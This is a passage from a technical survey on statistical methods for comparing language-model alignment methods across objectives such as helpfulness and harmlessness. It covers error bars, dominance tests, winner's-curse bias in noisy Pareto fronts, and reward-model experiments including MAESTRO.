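Sampling K responses to each prompt and averaging their scores divides the second term by K but leaves the first unchanged. Miller works through a case with pass-or-fail scores and prompts whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, and any further reduction requires more prompts. Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the model's sampling temperature, which makes its responses less random. Doing so changes the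 behaviour under study and can turn random variation within prompts into fixed differences between them, which resampling cannot reduce.

**Pairing.** Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a more precise result at no extra cost. Researchers subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and compute the standard error of those differences. If ρ is the correlation between the models' scores across prompts, then

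SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B).

Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1.0 point. If the models answered different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points. If they answered the same prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, it would be 0.9 points. The correlation is usually positive because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

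The variance formula assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related prompts. For example, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Clustered standard errors account for this by including the covariances between scores in the same group. When Miller computed them for Anthropic models, they were 3.05 times the ordinary standard errors on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. A safety benchmark that puts each harmful request into ten different jailbreak templates is clustered in the same way as DROP, so researchers who treat its prompts as independent may greatly overstate their precision.

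These formulas describe two particular trained models. A claim that one *method* dominates another must also account for variation between training runs, because the same method produces a different model with a different random seed. Garces Arias and colleagues cite work by Madaan and colleagues showing that random initialisation can change performance rankings. Suppose each method's average score has a standard deviation of one point between runs. With one run per method, this variation alone gives the difference in scores a standard error of 1.4 points, however many prompts the researchers use. With five runs per method, it falls to 0.6. Large models are expensive to train repeatedly, so many comparisons support a conclusion about two models but provide much weaker evidence about the methods behind them.

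The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that these error bars usually understate the uncertainty dramatically when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In an extreme case, a model refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test. Its scores don't vary, so the estimated standard error is zero. Yet a model that complied with 5.8% of such requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing all 50.

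*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure to the list of things that vary. A biased grader is a different problem, because larger samples do not remove its bias.

### Requiring every objective to pass

To claim strict dominance, researchers need evidence that A is better on every objective. They would naturally test each objective separately and claim dominance only if every test succeeds. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1982) proposed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for checking whether a product meets several quality standards at once.

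For each objective, divide A's gain over B by its standard error to get z. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires z to exceed 1.645, which happens only 5% of the time if the true gain is zero, and less often if A is truly worse. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain over B | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard error of the gain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| z | 2.2 | 1.3 |
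| One-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.091 |
| Lower 95% confidence bound on the gain | +0.5 | −0.3 |

A scores higher than B on both objectives, but its gain in harmlessness does not pass the test, so the researchers can claim only that A is more helpful, not that it dominates B. If the gain stayed at 1.2 points, they would need about 50% more prompts for it to pass.

Researchers can test each objective at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, because they claim dominance only if A passes every test. The correction is normally needed because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If A does not strictly dominate B, then A has no true advantage on at least one objective. To claim dominance wrongly, researchers would have to see A pass the test on that objective, and the chance of this is at most 5%. Requiring A to pass the other tests as well cannot make this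 error more likely. This holds even when the errors on different objectives are correlated.

The error rate reaches 5% only when A has no advantage on one objective and a very large one on all the others. If the two models are identical and their errors are independent across two objectives, A has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of passing both tests and a 25% chance of scoring higher on both.

By the same reasoning, a claim that A strictly dominates all five baselines also needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but a search for any baseline that A dominates does, because a false positive on just one baseline would produce a false claim.

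This protection reduces power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose the true gain on each of two objectives is 2.5 standard errors. Each test then detects its gain about 80% of the time, but if the errors are independent, both do so only 65% of the time. With five such objectives, all five tests detect their gains only 34% of the time. To restore 80% power, researchers need about 36% more prompts for two objectives and 82% more for five.

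Testing even one objective can require a large sample. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions, under plausible assumptions and with a two-sided 5% test. On 198 questions, the smallest difference that researchers could detect this reliably was about 13 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten. Many safety test sets have roughly 200 questions, so failing to find a significant difference on one of them is weak evidence about whether A is better.

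More powerful tests exist. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) gives one for normally distributed estimates with a known covariance. It has the same maximum error rate as the standard likelihood ratio test, which in this setting amounts to the simple rule above, but always has more power. The simple rule is still attractive because readers can apply it themselves to any paper that reports gains and standard errors.

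One can also estimate the probability that A dominates B. In the example it is about 90%, assuming independent, normal errors and no prior expectation about the gains. Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer (2014), in *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities*, review methods for calculating this probability in search algorithms with noisy objectives. Their own algorithm stops measuring an option once it is clear whether to select or reject it, and spends the remaining samples on the uncertain cases. Evaluators with a limited budget could do something similar if they correct their error rates for looking at the data repeatedly.

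### Showing that nothing got worse

Ordinary dominance allows A to tie with B on some objectives, but no finite sample can establish an exact tie, because data consistent with a difference of zero are also consistent with a small loss for A.

Researchers can instead choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to ignore, and test whether A's true score is above B's minus the margin. In the example, a margin of one point for harmlessness gives z = (1.2 + 1.0)/0.9 = 2.4, which passes. The researchers can then claim that A is more helpful and at most one point less harmless. Any margin above 0.3 would have passed, as the lower confidence bound in the table shows. Reporting that bound lets readers apply their own margins.

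This claim is weaker than dominance. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the results can make it just wide enough to pass. Small losses can also accumulate. If each new version of a model loses 0.9 points of harmlessness within a one-point margin, the model will have lost nine points after ten new versions, even though every comparison passed.

Researchers must also decide in advance which objective A is supposed to improve. If they accept an improvement on either of two objectives, they have two chances of a false positive. A simple correction is to test each improvement at the 2.5% level. Helpfulness would still pass in the example, because its z of 2.2 exceeds the stricter cutoff of 1.96.

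A common shortcut is to claim dominance when A is significantly better on one objective and not significantly worse on any other. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) call this the "one-test" and warn that its error rate exceeds the nominal level, often drastically. Suppose A is much more helpful than B and very slightly less harmless. A one-sided 5% test will miss the loss in harmlessness almost 95% of the time, so researchers using the shortcut will nearly always wrongly claim dominance. Even when the models are identical and their errors on two objectives are independent, the shortcut leads to a false claim that A dominates about 9% of the time, and that B dominates equally often.

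A non-significant loss may still be large, as an example from Miller shows. Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher in mathematics, with a standard error of 0.7. It scores 3.1 points lower in coding and 2.7 lower in multilingual mathematics, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7. Only the first difference is significant, and Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon. Under the shortcut of counting a non-significant loss as no loss, Galleon would even dominate. But the 95% interval for coding runs from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 1.0, so the data are compatible with a serious loss. Galleon would pass a non-inferiority test in coding only if the margin were set at more than six points.

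Treating the absence of a significant loss as evidence of no loss favors small evaluations, because using fewer prompts increases the standard errors and makes real losses harder to detect. Non-inferiority tests encourage larger evaluations, because a researcher with too few prompts will usually fail to show non-inferiority.

### When a change of scale reverses the result

All the tests so far compare averages, and a comparison of averages depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose A's responses to two prompts score 0 and 10 on some objective, while B's both score 4. A's average is 5 and B's is 4. Taking the square root of every score keeps the responses in the same order, but A's average becomes 1.6 and B's becomes 2.0, so B now has the higher average.

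Researchers can report reward-model results as raw scores or as win probabilities. Under the usual training formula, people prefer a response with score r to one with score 0 with probability σ(r), where σ is the same function used in training. A's average win probability is 75% and B's is 98%, so A could dominate on average reward and lose on average win rate, with the same responses and the same reward model. Adding a constant to the scores or changing their units cannot reverse the order of the averages, but a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can.

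Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of scores. Method A has first-order stochastic dominance over method B if, for every threshold t, A's share of responses scoring t or less is no larger than B's. When both have the same number of responses, this means that A's worst response scores at least as high as B's worst, its second worst at least as high as B's second worst, and so on. A's average utility is then at least as high as B's for every utility function that never falls as the score rises, so no order-preserving change of scale can reverse the result.

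In the example, neither model dominates, because A has both the worst response and the best one. Real models' score distributions often cross like this, so stochastic dominance leaves more pairs incomparable than a comparison of averages does.

Second-order stochastic dominance is easier to satisfy. A dominates B in this sense if the average score of A's worst 1% of responses is at least as high as that of B's worst 1%, and the same holds for the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. Every risk-averse evaluator, meaning one for whom each additional point is worth no more than the last, then likes A at least as much as B. With A's scores of 0 and 10, neither method dominates, because B has the higher average over the worst half of responses and A has the higher overall average. If A's scores were 0 and 8, the overall averages would be equal and B would dominate in this sense.

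### Tests of stochastic dominance

Exact dominance at every threshold is hard to establish from a sample, so researchers often test for "almost" dominance. They measure a violation ratio, which ranges from 0, when model A dominates model B, to 1, when B dominates A. For first-order dominance, they sort each model's scores from worst to best, square the gap at each rank, and divide the sum of the squared gaps where A is behind by the sum of all the squared gaps. If A scores 0 and 10 and B scores 4 and 4, the squared gaps are 16 and 36. A is behind only at the first rank, so its ratio is 16/52, or about 0.31.

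In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) developed tests for both orders. They estimate the uncertainty in the violation ratio by bootstrapping, recalculating the ratio on many random resamples of the data. To handle several metrics, they convert each score into a percentile among all the models' responses and combine the percentiles for each response into a weighted geometric mean. This requires choosing weights, which Pareto dominance was meant to avoid, and the results therefore concern one combined score.

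One study compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions using eight automatic metrics, most of which measure similarity to a reference answer. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common measure that counts how often a model beats the others but not by how much. It ranked close to last in the dominance tests because its worst responses were so poor. The second-order dominance ranking agreed well with one based on ChatGPT's judgements of the responses (rank correlation 0.7 to 0.75).

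A second experiment measured toxicity by having five models complete each of about 20,000 prompts ten times. Half of the prompts were toxic. An automatic classifier scored every completion on six kinds of toxicity. MosaicML's MPT 30B was the least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. When the classifier scored the prompt together with the completion, Falcon rose from fourth to second. The ten completions of each prompt form a cluster, so the roughly 200,000 completions per model carry less information than the same number of independent ones would.

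These rankings come from a *relative* test, which averages each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranks the model with the lowest average first. The test always produces an order, even among incomparable models. With only two models, one ranks above the other whenever its ratio is below 0.5. A model with scores of 0 and 10 would rank above one with scores of 4 and 4 in the first-order version, with a ratio of 0.31, but below it in the second-order version, with a ratio of 0.95. Neither result establishes dominance, and a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell how close either model came to dominating the other.

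Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, removed the need to combine the metrics. Their method pairs A's responses with B's. A dominates if some matching makes A's response at least as good as B's on every objective in every pair. Otherwise, the method looks for the matching with the smallest total shortfall. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions to minimize a total such as this one. The violation ratio compares this shortfall with the smallest total gap in both directions.

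This test can detect differences that separate tests on each objective would miss. Suppose half of A's responses are both helpful and harmless and the other half are neither, while half of B's are only helpful and the other half only harmless. Each model is helpful half the time and harmless half the time, so separate tests would find no difference. But a user who needs both qualities does better with A, because none of B's responses have both. A user satisfied with either quality does better with B, so neither model dominates. To detect these differences, researchers need both scores for the same response, so they can't use the common design with one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

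Exact optimal transport needs very large samples when there are many objectives, so Rioux and colleagues added a smoothing term that makes the estimate more stable and faster to compute. They proved that the resulting ratio is approximately normal in large samples and that bootstrapping gives valid error bars for it. On artificial data with five objectives and 100 samples, the ratio closely followed the degree of dominance they had built in. They then ranked the same 12 models on nine metrics, using samples of 100 to 5,000 responses. Their ranking agreed with ChatGPT's more closely than did the rankings from two methods that first combined the metrics into one score. They suggest this is because their method captures dependence between metrics. This agreement modestly supports using the test to rank models, but it doesn't show how often the test wrongly reports dominance. Measuring that would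 require cases where the truth is known.

Jansen and colleagues did run such a check, for a test of *generalized* stochastic dominance. This criterion considers only utility functions that reflect the size of differences between scores as well as the order of the scores. If one improvement is at least as large as another on every numerical objective, it must be worth at least as much. Dominance then has to hold under fewer utility functions, so more pairs of models are comparable. In the earlier example, one model scores 0 and 10 and the other scores 4 and 4. The step from 4 to 10 is larger than the step from 0 to 4, so it must be worth more, which puts the value of a 4 less than halfway between the values of a 0 and a 10. The first model therefore dominates. This result depends on the scale, so taking the square root of the scores could reverse it. Researchers who do not trust the scale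 of an objective can set the method to use only the order of its scores.

The test searches for the permitted utility function least favourable to method A and records A's advantage under it. It then shuffles the scores between the two methods many times to see how large that advantage would be by chance. The shuffling simulates methods with identical score distributions, so a significant result shows a difference in A's favour but does not strictly rule out that the two methods are incomparable. Jansen and colleagues would have preferred a test that ruled this out, but its null distribution seemed too difficult to analyse.

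Their simulation had seven artificial classifiers (programs that sort data into categories), with two quality scores and ten true dominance relations. They varied the size of the differences and the number of data sets, from 7 to 18, and ran each of the 12 combinations 25 times. In all 12, their test recovered the true relations at least as well as the rule that every objective must pass its own test. With at least 15 data sets and medium or large differences, it also did better than the one-test, even though that shortcut produces too many false positives.

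On real data, the results depended heavily on whether the test set a minimum rise in utility for each improvement. Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets using three quality measures. In the sample, gradient boosting dominated all the others. With the basic test, only one of the 56 possible dominance relations was significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests. Requiring utility to rise by at least 0.00001 with each improvement, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased this to 15 without changing the dominance relations in the sample. The threshold helps because the basic statistic can never exceed zero and so cannot distinguish slight dominance from overwhelming dominance. Even with the threshold, gradient boosting did not significantly dominate two of the other seven classifiers.

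Garces Arias and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, but tested whether an option is on the front. They took 50 prompts and collected six continuations of each, one by a human and five by the model Qwen 2.5 7B using different ways of choosing the next word. An automatic metric scored the texts, as did two of the researchers, who did not know where each text came from. To conclude that human writing was on the front, they had to reject, for each of the five alternatives, the hypothesis that it dominated the human text. They rejected all five hypotheses at the 5% level. This shows that human writing was undominated, but not that it was better than any of the alternatives. They also calculated that the result would remain significant if one of the 50 prompts came from an arbitrary different distribution, but not if two did.

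## Simulations of how noise distorts an estimated Pareto front

Researchers estimate a Pareto front by scoring many settings and keeping the ones that look undominated, so luck affects which ones they keep. This makes a test between them more complicated than a test between two methods picked before seeing any scores. To measure how much noise distorts the front, researchers run simulations in which they set the true scores, add noise, estimate the front from the noisy scores and compare it with the true one.

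### Three errors

Branke distinguishes three errors. Noise can exclude a good option from the front, include a dominated one, or lead a user to choose the wrong option from the front. All three occur in this invented example, in which a developer measures four settings of a steerable model:

| Setting | True helpfulness | True harmlessness | Measured helpfulness | Measured harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
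| P | 50 | 82 | 54 | 84 |
| Q | 65 | 70 | 62 | 67 |
| R | 63 | 66 | 66 | 69 |
| S | 80 | 54 | 79 | 52 |

Q truly dominates R, but R dominates Q in the measured scores, so the developer excludes Q from the front and includes R. A user who weights the objectives equally then compares measured averages of 69 for P, 67.5 for R and 65.5 for S, and picks P. P's true average is only 66, so the user would have done better with S, whose true average is 67. Offering the correct front of P, Q and S would not have prevented this mistake, because P would still have had the highest measured average.

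More data reduces some of these errors more than others. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that a front estimated from data can approximately recover every truly optimal option. However, the estimated front may also contain options that are close to truly optimal ones on some objectives but far from them on others.

### Branke's experiment

Lower scores are better in Branke's objectives. The standard R2 measure simulates users who each pick their favourite option, then averages over those picks. When the scores are noisy, R2 uses the measured score of each pick. Branke's alternative, nR2, still has users pick by measured scores but uses the true score of each pick in the average. Branke made the same change to the shortfall measure IGD+.

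Branke took one set of options and disturbed every score by a random amount between −η and η:

| Noise limit η | R2 | nR2 | IGD+ | nIGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.75 | 12.96 | 6.42 | 6.44 |
| 0.05 | 11.66 | 13.10 | 6.11 | 6.87 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 13.19 | 5.52 | 8.17 |
| 0.2 | 7.06 | 13.41 | 4.23 | 8.32 |

As the noise grew, R2, the standard measure, improved by 45%, although the options never changed. The corrected measure, which reflects what users actually got, worsened by 3.5%. These users judged options by weighted sums. When Branke gave them Tchebycheff utilities, which depend on the worst weighted shortfall, R2 improved from 1.11 to 0.84 and the corrected measure worsened from 1.11 to 1.33. Noise therefore improved R2 in both cases, but wrong choices hurt users with Tchebycheff utilities much more. The experiment used a single set of options and reports one value per noise level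 without error bars, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Many studies avoid the problem by scoring the final set on its true values. Branke objects that this gives an algorithm no credit for measuring its options accurately, even though users need accurate measurements to choose well.

### How luck puts a setting on the front

Suppose a developer tests eleven settings of a steerable model, the number Lee and colleagues used, and the model ignores the preference vector. All eleven settings then have the same true scores. If the errors are independent, about three will still look like a Pareto front.

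Ranking the settings by measured helpfulness shows why. Nothing dominates the first setting. The second is undominated only if it beats the first on harmlessness, which has probability 1/2. The third must beat both settings above it, which has probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of undominated settings is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11, or 3.02. Díaz and Golin (2018) note in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* that this sum holds for any two independent distributions. Undominated points always slope downwards on a plot, so these three would look like a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness even though none exists.

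The expected number of settings on the estimated front grows quickly with more objectives. A formula in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives 5.3 of the eleven settings for three objectives and 8.8 for five. Noise can also easily make a steerable method appear to beat an ordinary one. If a baseline has exactly the same true scores as the eleven settings, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will appear to dominate it, compared with 25% for a single competing model.

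The settings on the estimated front also look better than they are. With normally distributed errors, the highest of eleven measurements is on average 1.6 standard errors above the true value, compared with 1.2 for five measurements and 2.5 for a hundred.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. Testing more settings has the same effect as adding bidders.

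### The effect on hypervolume

Hypervolume, the area that a front dominates above a reference point, depends on the best score in each direction, so it has the same bias. Suppose the eleven identical settings truly score 50 on both objectives, with a standard error of two points. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the true hypervolume is 50 × 50 = 2,500, but the expected estimate is about 2,820. An ordinary model with the same true scores has only one point, and its estimate is correct on average. The steerable method would therefore appear 13% better only because the developer measured it eleven times.

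A closer reference point makes the relative error larger. With the reference point at (40, 40), the true hypervolume is 100, but the expected estimate for the eleven settings is about 166.

The bias is much smaller when neighbouring points on the front are many standard errors apart, because noise then rarely changes their order, and overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. A fine grid of preference vectors is more prone to the bias than a coarse one because neighbouring settings have nearly equal true scores, so a setting with favourable noise can appear to dominate its neighbour and remove it from the estimated front.

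In real searches, noise can also make a front look more varied than it is. Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, ran search algorithms on optics problems and simpler mathematical ones while randomly disturbing the inputs. One algorithm's fronts looked evenly spread, but the same solutions collapsed into a few clusters when the researchers recalculated them without noise. A developer could similarly mistake noise for varied trade-offs in a steerable model that barely responds to its preference vector. One safeguard is to check on new prompts that helpfulness still rises as its weight increases.

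In one of the optics problems, the best possible hypervolume was 0.475. At the highest noise level, the leading algorithm's reported hypervolume was 0.472, but the noise-free hypervolume of its solutions was 0.447, so the true shortfall was about nine times the reported one. Even so, noise hardly affected which algorithm performed best. Tests on the reported and the noise-free hypervolumes led to the same conclusions in almost all of the 18 combinations of problem size and noise level. All the algorithms had the same number of evaluations, which may have helped keep the comparison fair.

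### Scoring the chosen points again

In *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021) used known true scores to evaluate search algorithms that choose which option to measure next from noisy measurements. A standard algorithm kept searching near options that had scored well by luck, so its front was clumped. Their own algorithm averages the expected gain over many possible fronts that are compatible with the data. It found better fronts than the other algorithms on every noisy benchmark in the main comparison, and again did better in a further test with noise of up to 30% of each objective's range.

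Daulton and colleagues scored each algorithm by the hypervolume of the truly undominated options among all those it had tried, so lucky measurements did not raise its score. But an algorithm got full credit for finding a good option even if noisy scores made that option look dominated, so the score does not reflect exclusion errors or bad choices by users. It measures how well an algorithm searches, but not how useful its reported front is.

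When the true scores are unknown, researchers can approximate them by measuring the chosen options again. Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for avoidable crashes in a driving simulator whose results varied from run to run. They compared five approaches, each with 500 simulator runs per search. One ignored the noise, two ran each scenario two or five times, and two averaged each result with those of similar scenarios. The approach that ignored the noise had the largest hypervolume when calculated from the scores recorded during the search. That lead almost always disappeared when the researchers ran each selected scenario 30 more times and recalculated the hypervolume from the averages.

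When researchers re-measure the chosen options on new data, some usually turn out to be dominated, a problem that Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues studied in *Mind the Gap* (2022). If researchers drop those options, they are selecting on the new data too, and the bias returns. Developers could exploit this by submitting a great many options and relying on the new data to filter out the weak ones. Dropping options also ignores the users who had already chosen one of them.

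Feurer and colleagues therefore calculate two fronts. The optimistic front drops every chosen option that another one dominates on the new data. The pessimistic front drops every option that dominates another, as if each user had picked the worse of the two. They tried different settings of a random forest, a standard prediction program, on data about credit applicants. The objectives were precision and recall, which measure how many of the program's positive predictions are right and how many of the true positives it finds. The hypervolumes were:

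| Settings tried | Data used for selection | New data, optimistic | New data, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

Trying more settings always improved results on the data used for selection. On the new data, going from 200 to 500 settings improved the optimistic front but made the pessimistic one considerably worse, so it is unclear whether the extra search was worthwhile. After 200 settings, the random forest's pessimistic hypervolume was higher than the optimistic hypervolume of a simpler linear model (0.599), but the random forest did not dominate all of the linear model's points. Although this was one small data set, it shows that one model can have a higher hypervolume than another under a strict check on new data without dominating it.

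### A procedure for language models

Prompts are easy to divide, so researchers can use some to choose a front and others to score it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on the same separation, and notes that an evaluation avoids the winner's curse if the outcomes used in it play no part in the choice. To compare steerable methods A and B:

1. Give both methods the same number of settings and split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping related prompts together.
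2. Score every setting on the first half and find each method's front. For each of a fixed list of preference vectors, record which setting a user with those weights would choose.
3. Score the chosen settings on the second half, and report all of them, including any that are now dominated.
4. For each preference vector, take the second-half weighted score of the setting chosen in step 2. Average these scores for each method and compare the averages.
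5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Step 4 is a practical version of nR2 that uses fresh measurements in place of the true scores. In the earlier example of eleven identical settings, for a user who weights both objectives equally, the setting that looks best on the first half of the prompts appears to score about 53.2. On the second half it scores 50 on average, which is its true score.

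Hypervolume remains biased. If three identical settings reach the second half, the highest score on each objective will still be about 0.85 standard errors too high, so the hypervolume is too large. The individual settings' scores and the average in step 4 are safer to report, and the optimistic and pessimistic fronts show how much the hypervolume depends on which points are kept.

Splitting the prompts is unnecessary if the developer fixed the preference vectors beforehand and users get whatever the model returns for their vector. Nobody then chooses a setting because it scored well, so the average preference-weighted score over all the prompts is unbiased.

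Researchers can bootstrap the prompts to estimate the uncertainty of the whole procedure. They should resample within each half, because otherwise copies of one prompt could end up in both halves, and the luck that got a setting selected could also raise its score. Resampling only the second half measures the uncertainty in the scores of the settings already chosen. To also capture how the front might change with different prompts, researchers can resample both halves and choose the front again each time. They should use the same resampled prompts for both alignment methods, so that pairing reduces the noise in the estimated difference.

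Bootstrapping alone does not remove the winner's curse. If researchers choose and score settings on the same prompts, every resample again favours the settings that scored well by chance in the original data. Bootstrap intervals for a maximum can also be unreliable when several settings are nearly tied, which is another reason to choose settings on separate prompts.

A single split may be lucky, so it is worth repeating the procedure with many splits. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025) did this in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* when comparing search algorithms that each had several possible parameter settings. Comparing each algorithm's best result would have favoured algorithms that got lucky, so they used 20 of their 30 runs to choose the parameters and the other ten for the comparison, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The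 splits overlap heavily, so their results are not equivalent to 100 independent experiments.

The same split allows a formal test of whether A's front is better than B's. On the first half, the researchers match each of B's settings with the setting of A that most clearly dominates it. On the second half, they test every matched pair on every objective, and claim that A is better only if all the tests succeed. As with two single methods, this needs no correction for multiple tests. But with eleven settings of B and two objectives, all 22 tests must succeed, and A could easily fail one even if its front is really better.

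Pareto Testing (*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, 2022) has a similar structure but a more modest aim. It uses one part of the data to estimate the front and order its settings from most to least promising. It then uses the other part to test, in that order, whether each setting meets fixed limits on every risk, and stops at the first failure. Farzaneh and Simeone prove in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) that, with a 5% test level, the chance of approving any setting that breaks a limit is at most 5%. The proof works because the second part of the data does not influence the order.

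In one example, a wireless network had to keep average delays below a limit for two groups of users. Methods that checked only one group's delay broke the other group's limit in 83% and 87% of runs, while Pareto Testing controlled both. A developer could use Pareto Testing to find settings that meet minimum standards of helpfulness and harmlessness. To find settings that dominate a baseline, the developer would replace the fixed limits with tests of the difference from the baseline on the same prompts.

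### What independent, unbiased noise leaves out

The figure of 1.6 standard errors assumes that errors are independent across settings. But researchers usually test every setting on the same prompts, and an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together. This shared error doesn't affect which setting looks best, so the winner's curse is weaker than in the simple calculation. It does move the whole front, which matters if researchers compare it with a front measured on different prompts.

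The shape of the noise also affects which algorithms perform best. Budszuhn and colleagues compared normally distributed noise with skewed noise that could make an option look much worse than it was but only slightly better. Under the skewed noise, algorithms that measured each option a fixed number of times came first in 45% of comparisons, and in many of these cases one measurement was enough. Under normal noise, they came first in only 14%, because a few options looked far too good and misled the search. Safety scores near their maximum resemble the skewed case. If a model's true refusal rate for harmful requests is 99%, its measured score can be at most one percentage point too high but several points too low.

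Splitting the prompts into halves cannot reveal variation between training runs. All the settings of a steerable model come from one run, so a lucky run can raise the whole front on both halves.

Most importantly, these simulations assume that errors average out to zero, which may not be true of a reward model or a model grader. Suppose a grader scores refusals five points too high on harmlessness. The settings that refuse most will get inflated scores on the first half of the prompts, which makes them more likely to reach the front. Their scores will be just as inflated on the second half, so re-measuring with the same grader would appear to confirm them. *Decision System Engineering* makes the general point that when options have different biases, the winner is partly selected for its bias. Researchers therefore need a second measure of harmlessness that does not share the first grader's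 bias toward refusals.

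## Experiments scored by reward models

Most published claims that one alignment method has a better Pareto front than another come from experiments in which reward models score the responses. Reward models use little enough compute to score every method at every preference vector on thousands of prompts. But they make systematic errors, which do not average out, and the competing methods usually train on the same reward models that later score them.

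### The standard experiment

With two objectives, a typical experiment goes like this:

1. Take a base model, usually with seven or eight billion parameters, and fine-tune it on example responses.
2. Choose one reward model for each objective and leave it unchanged from then on.
3. Train each alignment method, starting from the fine-tuned model and using those reward models.
4. Fix a grid of preference vectors, often the eleven from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.
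5. At each preference vector, have each method answer every test prompt. Score every response with both reward models and average the scores, which gives one point per preference vector.
6. Plot each method's points as a front and compute its hypervolume.

With eleven preference vectors and 3,000 test prompts, each method produces 33,000 responses and needs 66,000 scores, far more than people could reasonably supply.

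The same few methods appear in most of these experiments:

- The oldest approach trains a separate model for each preference vector on the weighted sum of the rewards. Researchers call it MORLHF, for multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one specialist model per objective and averages the specialists' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. It never trains on the trade-offs in between. Bone Soups (2025) trains its specialists on uneven mixtures of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to match.
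- Rewards-in-Context, or RiC (2024), puts target reward scores in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on responses that earned those scores. To serve a user, it first converts the preference vector into target scores.
- Panacea (2024) inserts the weights into a small set of added parameters in every layer and trains on randomly drawn preference vectors.
- MO-ODPO puts the weights in the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, have the model write two responses, label the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and train the model directly on that pair.

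### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues developed MAESTRO, the method behind the steerable model described above, because they suspected that earlier methods trained models on the wrong preference weights. Those methods fix the distribution of weights in advance, but the best distribution depends on the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Training mostly on extreme weights recovered that front.

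Training on a fixed distribution of preferences can also make a model worse for a minority of users. Suppose a change to the model raises the score by one point for 90% of preferences and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, so training favours the change.

MAESTRO instead adjusts the distribution as training proceeds. It aims for

max over θ of min over α of E[w · J(θ, w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

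Here θ is the model's parameters, J(θ, w) is its list of average scores when the prompt contains weights w, and α controls whether the distribution of weights favours balanced weights, extreme ones or one objective. In each round, the model answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution, and the algorithm adjusts α to favour weights with which the model did relatively badly. It then updates the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

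Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, with each method. Their reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness are built on GPT-2 large, an older model with fewer than a billion parameters. The table gives the results on BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds, and the last three columns are preference-weighted scores.

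| Method | Hypervolume | Average | Worst-served preference | Best-served preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
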